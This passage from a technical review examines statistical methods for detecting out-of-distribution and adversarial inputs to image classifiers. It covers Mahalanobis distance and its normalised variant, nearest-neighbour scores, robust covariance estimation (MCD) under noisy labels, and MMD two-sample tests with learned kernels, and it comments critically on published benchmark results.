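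Because the method needs no classes, Erdil and colleagues could also apply it to a network that labels the parts of a brain scan, where they compared it with Bishop's approach, KDE on the raw input. They trained the network on one collection of scans and tested the detectors on scans from two other sites and on a different type of scan. KDE on raw scans had AUROCs of 39%, 17% and 62%, and the feature method had 90%, 97% and 96%. With another training collection, the raw method did far better, at 76% to 93%, but the feature method still scored higher each time. The logistic regression gives the feature method an advantage, but these are among the few direct comparisons of KDE on raw inputs and on features.

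### Near OOD and pretrained networks

Neither group tested the near OOD pair of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In 2021 the best published AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images with a CIFAR-100 classifier was about 85%, although several methods came close to 99% when detecting SVHN images. Fort and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 96% by changing the network rather than the score. They took networks already trained to classify ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, and trained them further on CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC of two scores on each network.

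| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller ResNet | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| Larger ResNet | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| Vision transformer with ResNet layers | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. The Mahalanobis score was about 4 points better than the softmax probability on this network, and over 14 points better on the best network than on the worst. Better classification does not explain the gap between networks, since the larger ResNet was slightly more accurate than the plain vision transformer.

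Pretraining makes the task easier, but this benefit may not carry over to other OOD inputs. ImageNet-21k includes many kinds of dogs, ships and trucks, so these networks already knew the CIFAR-10 classes that were supposed to be unfamiliar. Labels also helped, since a vision transformer pretrained on the same images without labels reached 88.8%, while one pretrained with labels reached 93.1%, even though both had about the same accuracy on CIFAR-100.

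Fort and colleagues sorted the two datasets by eye with an AUROC of 96%, so the best networks matched them. A detector with this AUROC is still not very good. If the scores of both datasets followed bell curves of equal width, it would miss about 20% of the OOD images at a 5% false alarm rate.

### How far away an input must be

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, used simulations to examine why near OOD inputs are hard to detect. Their training data followed a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in each of $d$ directions, and their OOD data followed the same distribution with its centre shifted by a distance $r$. The shift raises the mean squared Mahalanobis distance by $r^2$, but the squared distance of the training data already has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. In 2,000 dimensions, close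 to the 2,048 features of a ResNet-101, a shift of 8 raises the mean by 64, while the standard deviation is 63. Even a detector that used the true mean and covariance would have an AUROC of only 76%.

Estimating the covariance from limited data makes this worse. The table gives the shift that a Mahalanobis detector needs to reach an AUROC of 95% in this setting.

| Dimensions | Covariance known exactly | 5,000 training images | 2,500 training images |
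|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 512 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 2,000 | 12.4 | 14.1 | 18.9 |

The number of training images matters mainly when it is not much larger than the number of dimensions, and adding more images cannot remove the limit that comes from the number of dimensions itself. Maciejewski and colleagues make the effect of training set size look larger than it is. Their statistic for the difference between OOD and ordinary test data rose from 39 to 154 when the training set grew from 5,000 to 50,000, but they also increased the test data tenfold, and the statistic grows with the amount of test data. The corresponding AUROC would have risen only from about 71% to 75%.

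They then compared four distances on the same features. The Euclidean distance ignores the covariance, and the standardised Euclidean distance uses only the variance of each feature. The other two are Mahalanobis distances. One uses a separate covariance matrix for each class, and the other uses a single matrix shared by all classes, as Lee and colleagues did. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Training data and OOD data | Euclidean | Standardised | Shared covariance | Covariance per class |
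|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 93.0% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% |

No distance was best on every task. Of the four, the distance with a shared covariance did worst on both near OOD tasks and the plain Euclidean distance did best. Simulations that use the same covariance for both datasets cannot explain this. Lee and colleagues had found the opposite for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on small ImageNet pictures. The per-class results for CIFAR-100 also need caution, because 500 images per class are too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix for 1,664 features, and Maciejewski and colleagues don't explain how they handled this.

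Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian model to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix. The model described the training features less and less well, but OOD detection kept improving. The Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences in directions where the training features vary little. If the OOD images don't differ from the training images in those directions, this only adds noise.

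### Features of different lengths

The Mahalanobis score's results also vary widely between pretrained networks. With features from one vision transformer, which has 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the score missed 31.3% of the images in NINCO, an OOD set that its makers checked by hand for objects from the ImageNet classes. With features from SwinV2, a more accurate transformer at 87.1%, it missed 58.2%. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors, $\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$.

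If the features of a class followed a Gaussian distribution in 1,024 dimensions, their vectors would all have nearly the same length. SwinV2's feature vectors vary much more in length, both within classes and between them, which undermines the use of a shared covariance matrix. Suppose the features of class A have a length of about 10 and vary sideways with a standard deviation of 1, while those of class B have a length of about 30 and vary sideways with a standard deviation of 3. The shared variance is the average of 1 and 9, so the shared standard deviation is 2.2. An input 3 units to the side of A's mean is three of A's own standard deviations away, but only 1.3 shared standard deviations. An ordinary image of class B that is 6 units to the side of B's mean is 2.7 shared standard deviations away, so it looks more unusual than the input near A.

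Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance, and to do the same with new inputs:

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}$$

In the example, both classes then vary sideways by about 0.1. The stray input is three standard deviations from its class, and the ordinary image of class B is two from its own.

Short feature vectors also explain why SwinV2's Mahalanobis score rates black or single-colour images as typical. Such images activate a network only weakly, which makes their feature vectors short. The score missed more than 10% of the images in ten of 17 sets of artificial images of this kind. After normalisation, it didn't miss more than 10% in any set.

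Normalisation lowered the average miss rate on 41 of 44 ImageNet networks. Two of the exceptions were vision transformers whose feature lengths already behaved roughly as expected under a Gaussian. The average improvement was 7.6 points, but the benefit was very uneven. On one ResNet-50, the miss rate fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, which alone accounts for more than a point of that average.

### Current standing

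The main rival to the Mahalanobis score in recent comparisons is the nearest-neighbour score. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) defines it as the cosine distance from an input's features to the $k$-th nearest training features, which is large where training data are sparse. It is a close relative of KDE. If the $k$-th nearest of $n$ training points lies at distance $r_k$, a simple estimate of the density is

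$$\hat f(x) = \frac{k}{n\, v_d\, r_k^d}$$

where $v_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. Ranking inputs by $r_k$ is therefore the same as ranking them by this density, and the radius adapts to the data instead of staying fixed like a bandwidth. The cosine distance first removes the length of the features, as Müller and Hein do. The score doesn't need the whole training set either. *MahaVar* (2026) used a random 1% of it, about 13,000 images for ImageNet, with $k = 3$.

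The table gives average miss rates for different scores on the same features. The first two results columns come from Müller and Hein, who tested the ImageNet networks on five OOD sets. The last column comes from *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025), which used a different selection of ImageNet networks.

| Score | 44 ImageNet networks | 8 CIFAR-100 networks | NINCO, other selection |
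|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 52.7% | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9% | 50.9% | 49.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 52.5% | 46.5% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 34.9% | 44.1% | 45.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | not given | 42.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9% | not given | 42.1% |

The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the squared distance to the centre of the whole training set from the squared distance to the nearest class. This cancels much of the variation unrelated to the classes. The relative score did better than the ordinary distance in the last column, but worse after normalisation on Müller and Hein's networks.

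The benefit of normalisation also depends on the network. Müller and Hein report an average improvement of 10.9 points on NINCO, but *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* reports only 1.5. For DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images, normalisation raised the miss rate from 42.4% to 44.5%. Using the largest class score instead gave a miss rate of 37.2%.

A low miss rate may also reflect an easy OOD set. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the nearest-neighbour score on DINOv2 features missed 5.7% of the plant and animal images from iNaturalist but 43.3% of the scene images from Places. In the other study, the miss rate for DINOv2 on NINCO was 54.7%.

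None of these comparisons includes an ordinary kernel density estimate. *MOOD* (2026) tests one, but for predicting the properties of materials, so it is uncertain how well KDE would do on modern image features. The nearest-neighbour results suggest that it would beat the softmax probability and lose to a normalised Mahalanobis distance, but a well-chosen bandwidth could change that.

### Whether features can answer the question

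Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot solve the problem, because unusual features are only a proxy for an input coming from another distribution. They divide the resulting errors into two kinds.

Some OOD inputs have features that are indistinguishable from those of the training data. To measure how many, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet features from those of a particular OOD set. The classifier made errors on difficult sets even though it was trained on OOD examples that no real detector could have. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible, which slightly overstates the result, because a nonlinear detector might separate features that a linear classifier cannot.

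In other cases the features contain the difference, but irrelevant directions obscure it. Li and colleagues searched for the 32 to 256 combined features on which the Mahalanobis distance best detected a given OOD set. Using only these raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best features for ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist, so one cannot know which features to use without knowing what the OOD inputs will be.

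Pretraining is the best reply to this argument. A network trained on thousands of classes has learned many more distinctions than one trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. Müller and Hein found that, for the ConvNeXt network design, the normalised Mahalanobis score missed 44.6% of OOD images when the network was trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and 24.3% when it was first pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The network with the lowest average miss rate, 17.7%, was also pretrained.

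Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining generally helps but deny that it removes the problem. With the largest DINOv2 network, their linear classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical score did considerably worse. An experiment by Fort and colleagues supports both points. When they gave a pretrained vision transformer one labelled image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, its AUROC for detecting those classes rose from 96% to 98.7%. The features already contained most of the information needed to recognise the classes, but the detector needed labelled examples to make full use of it.

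In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from 655 mislabeled images in ImageNet's validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a fish called a Denison barb, labeled "electric ray". These images went through the same collection process as the in-distribution ones, so a detector cannot rely on differences in source or style. They are also unusually difficult because each had passed ImageNet's human checks.

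Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 scores on eight classifiers. Versions of the normalised Mahalanobis distance were best on six of the eight, but sometimes by only 2 or 3 points, not much more than the uncertainty from testing on 655 images. The best combination of score and classifier, the normalised relative Mahalanobis score on DINOv3, missed 64.4% of the OOD images. DINOv3 has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.7 billion images.

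## The Minimum Covariance Determinant with contaminated training data, 2019 to 2026

Most Mahalanobis detectors for image classifiers use the ordinary mean and covariance of the training features. This is reasonable if nearly every training image matches its label, but large datasets often contain many wrong labels. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, give the example of Open Images, a public collection with 70 million machine-generated labels. MCD fits only the most compact part of the data, so it might give a better detector when many labels are wrong. There is little evidence for this, because most experiments with MCD on network features measured something other than OOD detection.

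### What wrong labels do to a distance score

In the earlier example, two classes follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on −5 and 5. Suppose a fifth of the points labelled as each class really belong to the other. The ordinary mean of class A moves from −5 to −3, and its standard deviation grows from 1 to 4.1 because the points labelled A now come from both clusters. With the usual cut-off of 2.24 standard deviations, the detector accepts everything between about −12 and 12, including the empty region around 0. MCD with half of the data finds the compact group at −5 and gives a standard deviation of about 1.3. An input at 0 then lies 3.9 standard deviations from the nearest class, so the detector flags it.

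In this example, the ordinary means are −3 and 3, so the boundary halfway between them is still at 0 and the classifier labels almost every new point correctly. Wrong labels can therefore make a detector useless while barely affecting the classifier built on the same estimates.

### Classifying with wrong labels

In 2019, Lee and colleagues tested MCD for classification; Lee was also first author of the 2018 paper on the Mahalanobis detector. They gave a share of the training images random wrong labels, trained a network as usual, and replaced only its final step. In the network's features, correctly labelled images still formed clusters, and the mislabelled ones lay around them as outliers.

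For a class with $n$ images and $d$ features, the method keeps $h = (n+d+1)/2$ images, rounded down. It starts from a random subset of that size and applies at most two C-steps, because further steps made little difference. It then averages the class covariance matrices into one, weighted by subset size, and assigns each new image to the most probable class under the resulting Gaussians. A random half of the data has about the same share of wrong labels as the whole, unlike the small starting samples of FAST-MCD, so only the C-steps can reduce that share.

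The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet, a network in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly.

| Wrong labels | Softmax | Ordinary estimate | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 20% | 81.0% | 85.1% | 86.5% |
| 40% | 72.3% | 76.8% | 80.3% |
| 60% | 55.4% | 60.1% | 67.7% |

With clean labels, the three methods perform practically equally. MCD's advantage grows with the share of wrong labels and also depends on the network. With 60% wrong labels, MCD beat the ordinary estimate by 7.5 points on the DenseNet but by only 2.1 on a ResNet. These figures measure classification accuracy, not OOD detection, and every test image belonged to one of the ten classes.

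The theory of MCD does not guarantee the result with 60% of labels wrong. With 5,000 images per class and 512 features, the subset size $h$ is 2,756 and the breakdown value is 44.9%. Only about 2,000 of the images labelled "cat" would really show cats, so the subset must include at least 756 wrong ones. MCD probably still helped because the wrong images came from nine different classes, about 333 from each, so cats were still by far the largest group.

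Label errors are harder to remove when they are less random. Lee and colleagues also let weak classifiers label most of the training images. The classifiers confused cats with dogs much more than with cars, and 32% to 38% of their CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. With these labels, a version of the method that combines several layers beat softmax by only 1 to 2 points, compared with 9.5 points when 40% of the labels were wrong at random. Dogs labelled "cat" lie close to the real cats in feature space, so a compact subset can easily include them.

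Another experiment replaced 60% of CIFAR-10's training images with OOD images from other datasets but kept the labels, so a chair might be labeled "bird". The combined version raised accuracy from 79.0% to 83.4% when the replacements came from CIFAR-100, but by only 0.2 points when they came from ImageNet. A detector fitted to such data in the ordinary way could learn to accept chairs. MCD might prevent this, but the experiment tested only the network's classification accuracy on genuine CIFAR-10 images.

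### Frames from the wrong game

*A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) directly compares the two estimates as OOD scores in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The study used networks that play six Atari video games. Each network receives the game's images and chooses an action, so the actions can serve as classes.

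They reduced the network's 512 features to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then estimated a mean and covariance for each action, either in the ordinary way or with MCD. The detector flagged a frame if its squared distance to the nearest action exceeded the chi-square cut-off for a 5% false alarm rate. Half of the test frames were ordinary and half abnormal, so a detector that flags nothing would have an accuracy of 50%.

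The abnormal frames included adversarial examples and frames from other games. In some runs, Zhang and colleagues also mixed abnormal frames of the same kind into the data used to fit the detector. The table shows averages of the results in their appendix. These averages use the weakest of three attack strengths for the adversarial frames and two other games for each of the six games.

| Abnormal share of the fitting data | Adversarial, ordinary | Adversarial, MCD | Other games, ordinary | Other games, MCD |
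|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 95% | 58% | 87% |
| 1% | 90% | 94% | 52% | 71% |
| 10% | 69% | 91% | 50% | 55% |

For adversarial frames, MCD and the ordinary estimate do about equally well when the training data is clean, and contamination badly hurts only the ordinary estimate, as expected. For frames from other games, however, MCD has its largest advantage when the training data is clean and loses most of it at 10% contamination.

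MCD's advantage on clean data may come largely from the fixed cut-off. Suppose 90% of the training data follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and 10% follow one with standard deviation 5, both centred on 0. The ordinary standard deviation is 1.84, which puts the cut-off at 4.1. MCD with half of the data gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 and a cut-off of 2.5. The MCD detector therefore flags an OOD input at 3, while the ordinary detector misses it. Both detectors have the same AUROC because they rank all inputs by their distance from 0. MCD only sets a stricter threshold, which also raises the false alarm rate from 4% to about 7%.

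The results on the strongest adversarial attack fit this explanation. With clean fitting data, the ordinary distance was more accurate than MCD on this attack in all six games, by 0.9 to 6.1 points. If both detectors caught nearly all of the attacked frames, MCD's lower accuracy must come from extra false alarms. Zhang and colleagues report no AUROC, so it is unclear from their results how much of MCD's advantage would remain if both detectors' thresholds were set on held-out frames.

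When the fitting data for the game Asterix included 10% frames from Breakout, the MCD detector's accuracy was 43.3%, and it flagged genuine frames more often than foreign ones, by 13 percentage points. This failure may come from fitting each action separately. The network had learned nothing about Breakout, so it might choose the same action for nearly every Breakout frame. If the genuine frames were spread evenly over nine actions, the foreign frames would then make up half of the data for that action, more than MCD can withstand. If the foreign frames also resembled one another closely, MCD would fit them instead of the genuine frames.

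Tutankham was the only game for which MCD kept an accuracy above 90% on both foreign games at this level. Individual figures may also be unreliable, because the paper's main table and its appendix disagree in places. For one pair of games, they give 62.0% and 88.5% for what appears to be the same test.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the detectors while the networks were still learning to play, and discarded suspicious data. The ordinary distance sometimes did better than MCD in this setting. They suggest that MCD lost information because its features alone were reduced to 50, to save computing time.

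### How many images MCD needs

Reducing the number of features is often necessary, and it also saves time. An ordinary covariance matrix can be inverted only if there are more images than features, and MCD needs still more images. The table applies Hubert and colleagues' rule of more than five images per feature.

| Dataset | Images per class | Invertible ordinary covariance | MCD advisable |
|---|---|---|---|
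| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | up to 4,999 features | fewer than 1,000 |
| ImageNet | at most 1,300 | up to 1,299 features | fewer than 260 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | up to 499 features | fewer than 100 |

Even when there are enough images, as there are for CIFAR-10 and the 512 features of a ResNet-18, MCD loses accuracy by leaving some of them out. On clean Gaussian data, a covariance matrix estimated from all 5,000 images makes the squared distances of new images about 11% too large on average. With a random subset of 2,756 images, the size that gives MCD its highest breakdown value, the distances would be 23% too large.

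A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but an ImageNet class has only 1,300 images, so the covariance matrix of one class has zero variance in at least 749 directions. The formula for $h$ gives 1,674 images, more than the class contains. For CIFAR-100, with 512 features and 500 images per class, it gives 506, so the 2019 experiments must have used a different setting if their CIFAR-100 ResNet had 512 features.

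Pooling the classes gives MCD enough images per feature. One can subtract a robust centre from each class and fit a single MCD to all 1.28 million ImageNet images, about 625 per feature. But MCD would then select more images from classes whose features vary little. In the earlier example from *Mahalanobis++*, the features of class B varied three times as much as those of class A. If the two classes were equally large, the most compact half of the pooled data would come mostly from A, and MCD would treat many ordinary images of B as outliers.

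### Random projections

PCA reduces the number of features, but it is sensitive to contamination because a group of outliers can create a direction of large variance. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, therefore use random directions to find mislabelled medical images. They cite estimates that radiologists make errors in 3% to 5% of their daily work, so even expert labels need checking.

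One method works on the features of a network trained to distinguish two classes. It projects them onto the line between the two class means and onto several random directions, then fits a Gaussian to each class with MCD. For each training image, it divides the density under the other class by the density under the labeled class, using densities averaged over several sets of random directions. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the method treats the label as wrong. In one example, further training on the corrected labels reduced test errors by 33.8%.

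Like a class probability, this ratio shows only which of the two classes fits better, so it cannot replace an OOD score. It could still help an OOD detector indirectly, because an ordinary covariance estimate may be good enough once the labels are correct.

Random projection roughly preserves straight-line distances, but it can shrink Mahalanobis distances because it mixes directions of small and large variance. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and an OOD input differs from the mean by 1 in the second feature only. Its Mahalanobis distance is 10, but after projection onto the diagonal between the two features, the input is only 0.1 standard deviations from the mean. Using more random directions makes such a loss less likely but requires more images.

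### Outlying values and shared patterns

The 2026 framework of Zhang and colleagues (not the group that studied Atari games) also applies random projection before MCD. It also changes MCD itself in two ways.

Ordinary MCD is casewise, meaning that it keeps or drops whole observations. This wastes data if only a few values in each observation are wrong. If 1% of all values were wrong at random, only 0.6% of images with 512 features would have no wrong value, and no clean half of the data would exist. Cellwise MCD can drop single values instead. It minimises

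$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ln\det\Sigma_i + \text{MD}_i^2 + d_i\ln 2\pi\right) + \sum_{j=1}^{d} b_j m_j$$

where $\Sigma_i$ and $\text{MD}_i$ are the covariance matrix and Mahalanobis distance for the $d_i$ values kept from observation $i$. The number of values dropped from feature $j$ is $m_j$, and $b_j$ is a penalty for each of them. At least $h$ values of every feature must remain.

The algorithm decides whether to keep a value by comparing it with a prediction from the other values kept in the same observation. In the earlier example of two measurements with a correlation of 0.9, neither value of the point (2, −2) is unusual alone. But given a first value of 2, the second has an expected value of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so −2 is 8.7 standard deviations below the expected value. After choosing which values to keep, the algorithm re-estimates the mean and covariance, then repeats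 both steps.

Typing mistakes and broken sensors can cause cellwise errors in a table. Such errors are less obviously a problem for network features, because every value in the last layer depends on much of the image. A mislabelled image is usually wrong as a whole, and ordinary MCD handles that case.

The other change is a compromise between a separate covariance matrix for each class and a single matrix for all. The joint estimate writes the covariance of features $i$ and $j$ in class $k$ as a product:

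$$\sigma_{ij}^{(k)} = \theta_{ij}\,\gamma_{ij}^{(k)}$$

All classes share $\theta_{ij}$, and each class $k$ has its own $\gamma_{ij}^{(k)}$. A penalty pushes weak entries to zero, and if $\theta_{ij}$ becomes zero, features $i$ and $j$ are treated as uncorrelated in every class. The size of $\theta_{ij}$ is the root mean square of the correlations across classes. If the correlation is 0.6 in one class and −0.6 in another, the root mean square is 0.6, whereas a plain average would be zero and hide the connection.

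Zhang and colleagues also set a lower limit on the variance in every direction, so the matrices stay invertible even with few images. They prove that the estimates remain bounded as long as the contaminated share of every class stays below $(n-h+1)/n$, so one badly labelled class can be enough to break the joint estimate.

### Results on images

For images, Zhang and colleagues tested only the detection of adversarial examples. Their framework matched or beat Ma and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method and the 2018 Mahalanobis detector in simpler cases, such as two basic attacks on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than the 2018 detector against two stronger attacks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unstable covariance estimates with many classes and dimensions. The information lost in random projection may also have contributed.

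The comparison does not isolate the effect of MCD, because the 2018 detector also differs in other ways, such as using a single covariance matrix for all classes. Zhang and colleagues also describe no deliberate contamination of the training images, so the test provides little evidence about MCD's main strength, its robustness to outliers in the training data.

Neither casewise nor cellwise MCD was consistently better in their experiments on text. For finding false statements in generated text without reference material, the cellwise version had an AUROC of 75.1% and the casewise version 60.8%. For recognising text written by one of Google's Gemini models, the casewise version had the higher AUROC, 79.8% against 73.7%. Yoo and colleagues (2022) also used MCD with text classifiers, but their method, robust density estimation, was for detecting texts in which an attacker had swapped words.

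No study appears to have compared how well MCD and the ordinary covariance detect natural OOD images using features from a standard image classifier. The Atari experiments come closest, but their fixed cut-off makes them hard to interpret. A better test would be simple to run. One could mislabel some of CIFAR-10's training images, train a network on the full training set, fit both estimates to the network's features, and compare their AUROCs on SVHN and CIFAR-100.

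## Maximum Mean Discrepancy with learned features, 2019 to 2026

MMD with a Gaussian kernel on pixels had missed adversarial CIFAR-10 photographs even in sets of 10,000. From 2019, researchers applied the test to network features or trained the kernel, and could then detect many attacks from batches of 50 images. Most of this work concerns adversarial examples, and fewer experiments used images of unfamiliar objects.

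### Monitoring inputs in batches

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of compressing images before testing a batch for a shift. They altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 data, for example by adding noise to images, rotating them, perturbing them to fool the classifier or removing part of one class, and they varied the share of images affected. They compressed the images with principal component analysis, random projections, autoencoders (networks that learn to compress an image and reconstruct it) or a trained classifier. They then applied either MMD to all the compressed values together or a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each value separately. This test compares two samples by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

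Testing each of a classifier's softmax probabilities separately worked best overall. With ten classes, this means ten tests, each at the 0.5% level to keep the batch's false alarm rate below 5%. MMD had no general advantage, even though it can detect changes in how the values vary together, which separate tests miss. The Alibi Detect software has built-in options to compress inputs for its drift tests, including MMD, using softmax probabilities or an untrained encoder.

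A running system needs a rule for when to test. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes testing either a queue of recent inputs whenever enough have accumulated, or a window that slides along the stream. After an alarm, the system can slow requests from the source, run a detector that needs more computation or pass the inputs to a person. Large batches delay the alarm. At one image per second, a batch of 1,000 takes about 17 minutes to fill, and the classifier has labelled all the images by then. With a sliding window, the system reacts sooner but runs many more tests, each of which can raise a false alarm.

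### Training the kernel

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, trained a neural network to serve as part of the kernel. The goal of the training is high power. When two distributions differ and both samples have size $n$, the estimate of squared MMD is approximately normal around the true value with a standard deviation of $\sigma_1/\sqrt{n}$. If the test raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds $r/n$, its power is approximately

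$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\text{MMD}^2}{\sigma_1} - \frac{r}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma_1}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $z$. As $n$ grows, the left-hand term grows and the other shrinks, so training maximises the ratio

$$J = \frac{\text{MMD}^2}{\sigma_1}$$

Maximising MMD alone could lead to a less powerful test. Suppose one kernel gives a squared MMD of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.05, another gives 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and both have a threshold of 0.01. The first kernel has twice the squared MMD, but its power is 73%, compared with 84% for the second.

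The kernel combines features $\phi(x)$ with the original pixels:

$$k(x,y) = \big[(1-\varepsilon_0)\,\kappa(\phi(x),\phi(y)) + \varepsilon_0\big]\,q(x,y)$$

Here $\kappa$ is a Gaussian kernel on the features, $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and $\varepsilon_0$ is a number between 0 and 1. The $\varepsilon_0$ term keeps the kernel characteristic even if the network gives different images the same features. Squared MMD is linear in the kernel, so the squared MMD of a sum of kernels is the sum of their squared MMDs. With this kernel, it is therefore at least $\varepsilon_0$ times the squared MMD from $q$ alone, which is positive whenever the distributions differ.

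The test needs different images from the ones used to train the kernel. A flexible network can learn features that separate the two samples, which makes MMD large even if both samples come from the same distribution. A permutation test on the same images would then raise a false alarm, because the kernel was fitted to the original division and not to the shuffled ones. Retraining the kernel for every shuffle would solve this, but 100 shuffles would require training 101 kernels. Liu and colleagues instead train on one part of each sample and test on the rest, which leaves fewer images for the test.

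One of their comparisons was between the CIFAR-10 test images and CIFAR-10.1, a later collection meant to follow the same distribution. Classifiers are consistently less accurate on CIFAR-10.1, which suggested a shift. *CADet* (Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) reports that the trained kernel detected the difference in 74.4% of tests with samples of 2,000 images, while two other learned tests detected it in 58.8% and 52.9%.

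### Three causes of the failure on CIFAR-10

Gao and colleagues repeated the failed MMD experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, identified three causes of the failure, and worked out a remedy for each.

They replaced the weak kernel on pixels with one of the same form as Liu and colleagues' kernel, but with features taken from the classifier under attack. An attack has to change these features to change the label. The MMD between ordinary and adversarial images was larger in the late layers of a ResNet-18 than in the early ones, and they used the layer just before the class scores. Because the classifier stays fixed, training sets only $\varepsilon_0$ and the two bandwidths. A run took about 13 seconds, compared with 47 for the kernel with a trained network and one second for the plain Gaussian test.

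The remedy for the untuned bandwidth was to choose these three numbers by maximising $J$. In the experiments, Gao and colleagues tuned the kernel on 500 ordinary and 500 adversarial images, then tested on other images. A defender who follows this procedure therefore needs a substantial sample of the suspicious data before running any test.

The third cause was dependence among the adversarial images. If an attacker makes four altered versions of each photograph, 500 adversarial images come from only 125 originals. Gao and colleagues measured dependence between random subsets of such images with a kernel statistic that is zero in theory for independent data. The statistic was 14% higher for the most heavily altered images than for ordinary ones. This is weak evidence of dependence, because the ordinary images also had a positive value and the alteration itself may affect the statistic.

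Gao and colleagues replaced shuffling with the wild bootstrap to allow for dependence. This method multiplies the terms of the MMD estimate by random weights. The weights of neighbouring images have a correlation of $e^{-1/l}$, so a large $l$ lets the resampled values reflect dependence between neighbours. They chose $l = 0.2$ because it brought the false alarm rate on ordinary images closest to 5%, but this makes the correlation less than 0.01, so the weights were practically independent. They report that the bootstrap corrected the error rate in their two examples of dependent data, but with this setting it could hardly account for strong dependence between neighbours.

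Dependence among adversarial images also matters less for a monitor than the argument suggests, because an alarm on a batch of them is correct whether or not they are dependent. The greater danger is dependence among ordinary inputs, such as consecutive video frames, because it can cause false alarms.

With these changes, MMD detected attacks that the Gaussian test on pixels had missed. Gao and colleagues show most of their results only as curves, but Zhou and colleagues later measured the same method on a ResNet-18 with batches of 50 adversarial CIFAR-10 images. Across five attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, the test detected 95% to 100% of the batches. It detected 48% to 99% when the limit was 4 steps, and 15% to 19% when it was 1 step.

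Gao and colleagues also tried MMD on Mahalanobis scores and on Ma and colleagues' nearest-neighbour measure. Both versions had false-alarm rates far above 5% on ordinary images. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the scores reacting to any small disturbance. That explanation seems incomplete, because a valid resampling test still controls false alarms with sensitive features if it treats both samples alike. Gao and colleagues may have treated the samples differently, for example by using only one of them to set the scores' reference values.

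The test still worked when the attacker targeted a ResNet-34 and the defender used features from a ResNet-18, or the reverse. However, Zhou and colleagues found that for one strong combination of attacks, the test's power fell from 99.5% when attacker and defender used the same ResNet-18 to between 36.5% and 39.8% when the attacker used a wider ResNet or a transformer.

### Features learned without labels

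A classifier's features can discard differences between images that are not needed to tell its classes apart. Guille-Escuret and colleagues therefore used contrastive learning, which needs no labels. This method makes two randomly altered versions of each training image, using changes such as crops, flips and colour shifts, and trains the network to give versions of the same image similar features and versions of different images dissimilar ones. To do this, the network has to keep much of what distinguishes one image from another.

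They trained a ResNet-50 in this way on ImageNet and used the cosine similarity of its features as the kernel. If $z(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$ divided by its length, then $k(x,y) = z(x)^\top z(y)$ and

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \lVert \mathbb{E}\,z(x) - \mathbb{E}\,z(y) \rVert^2$$

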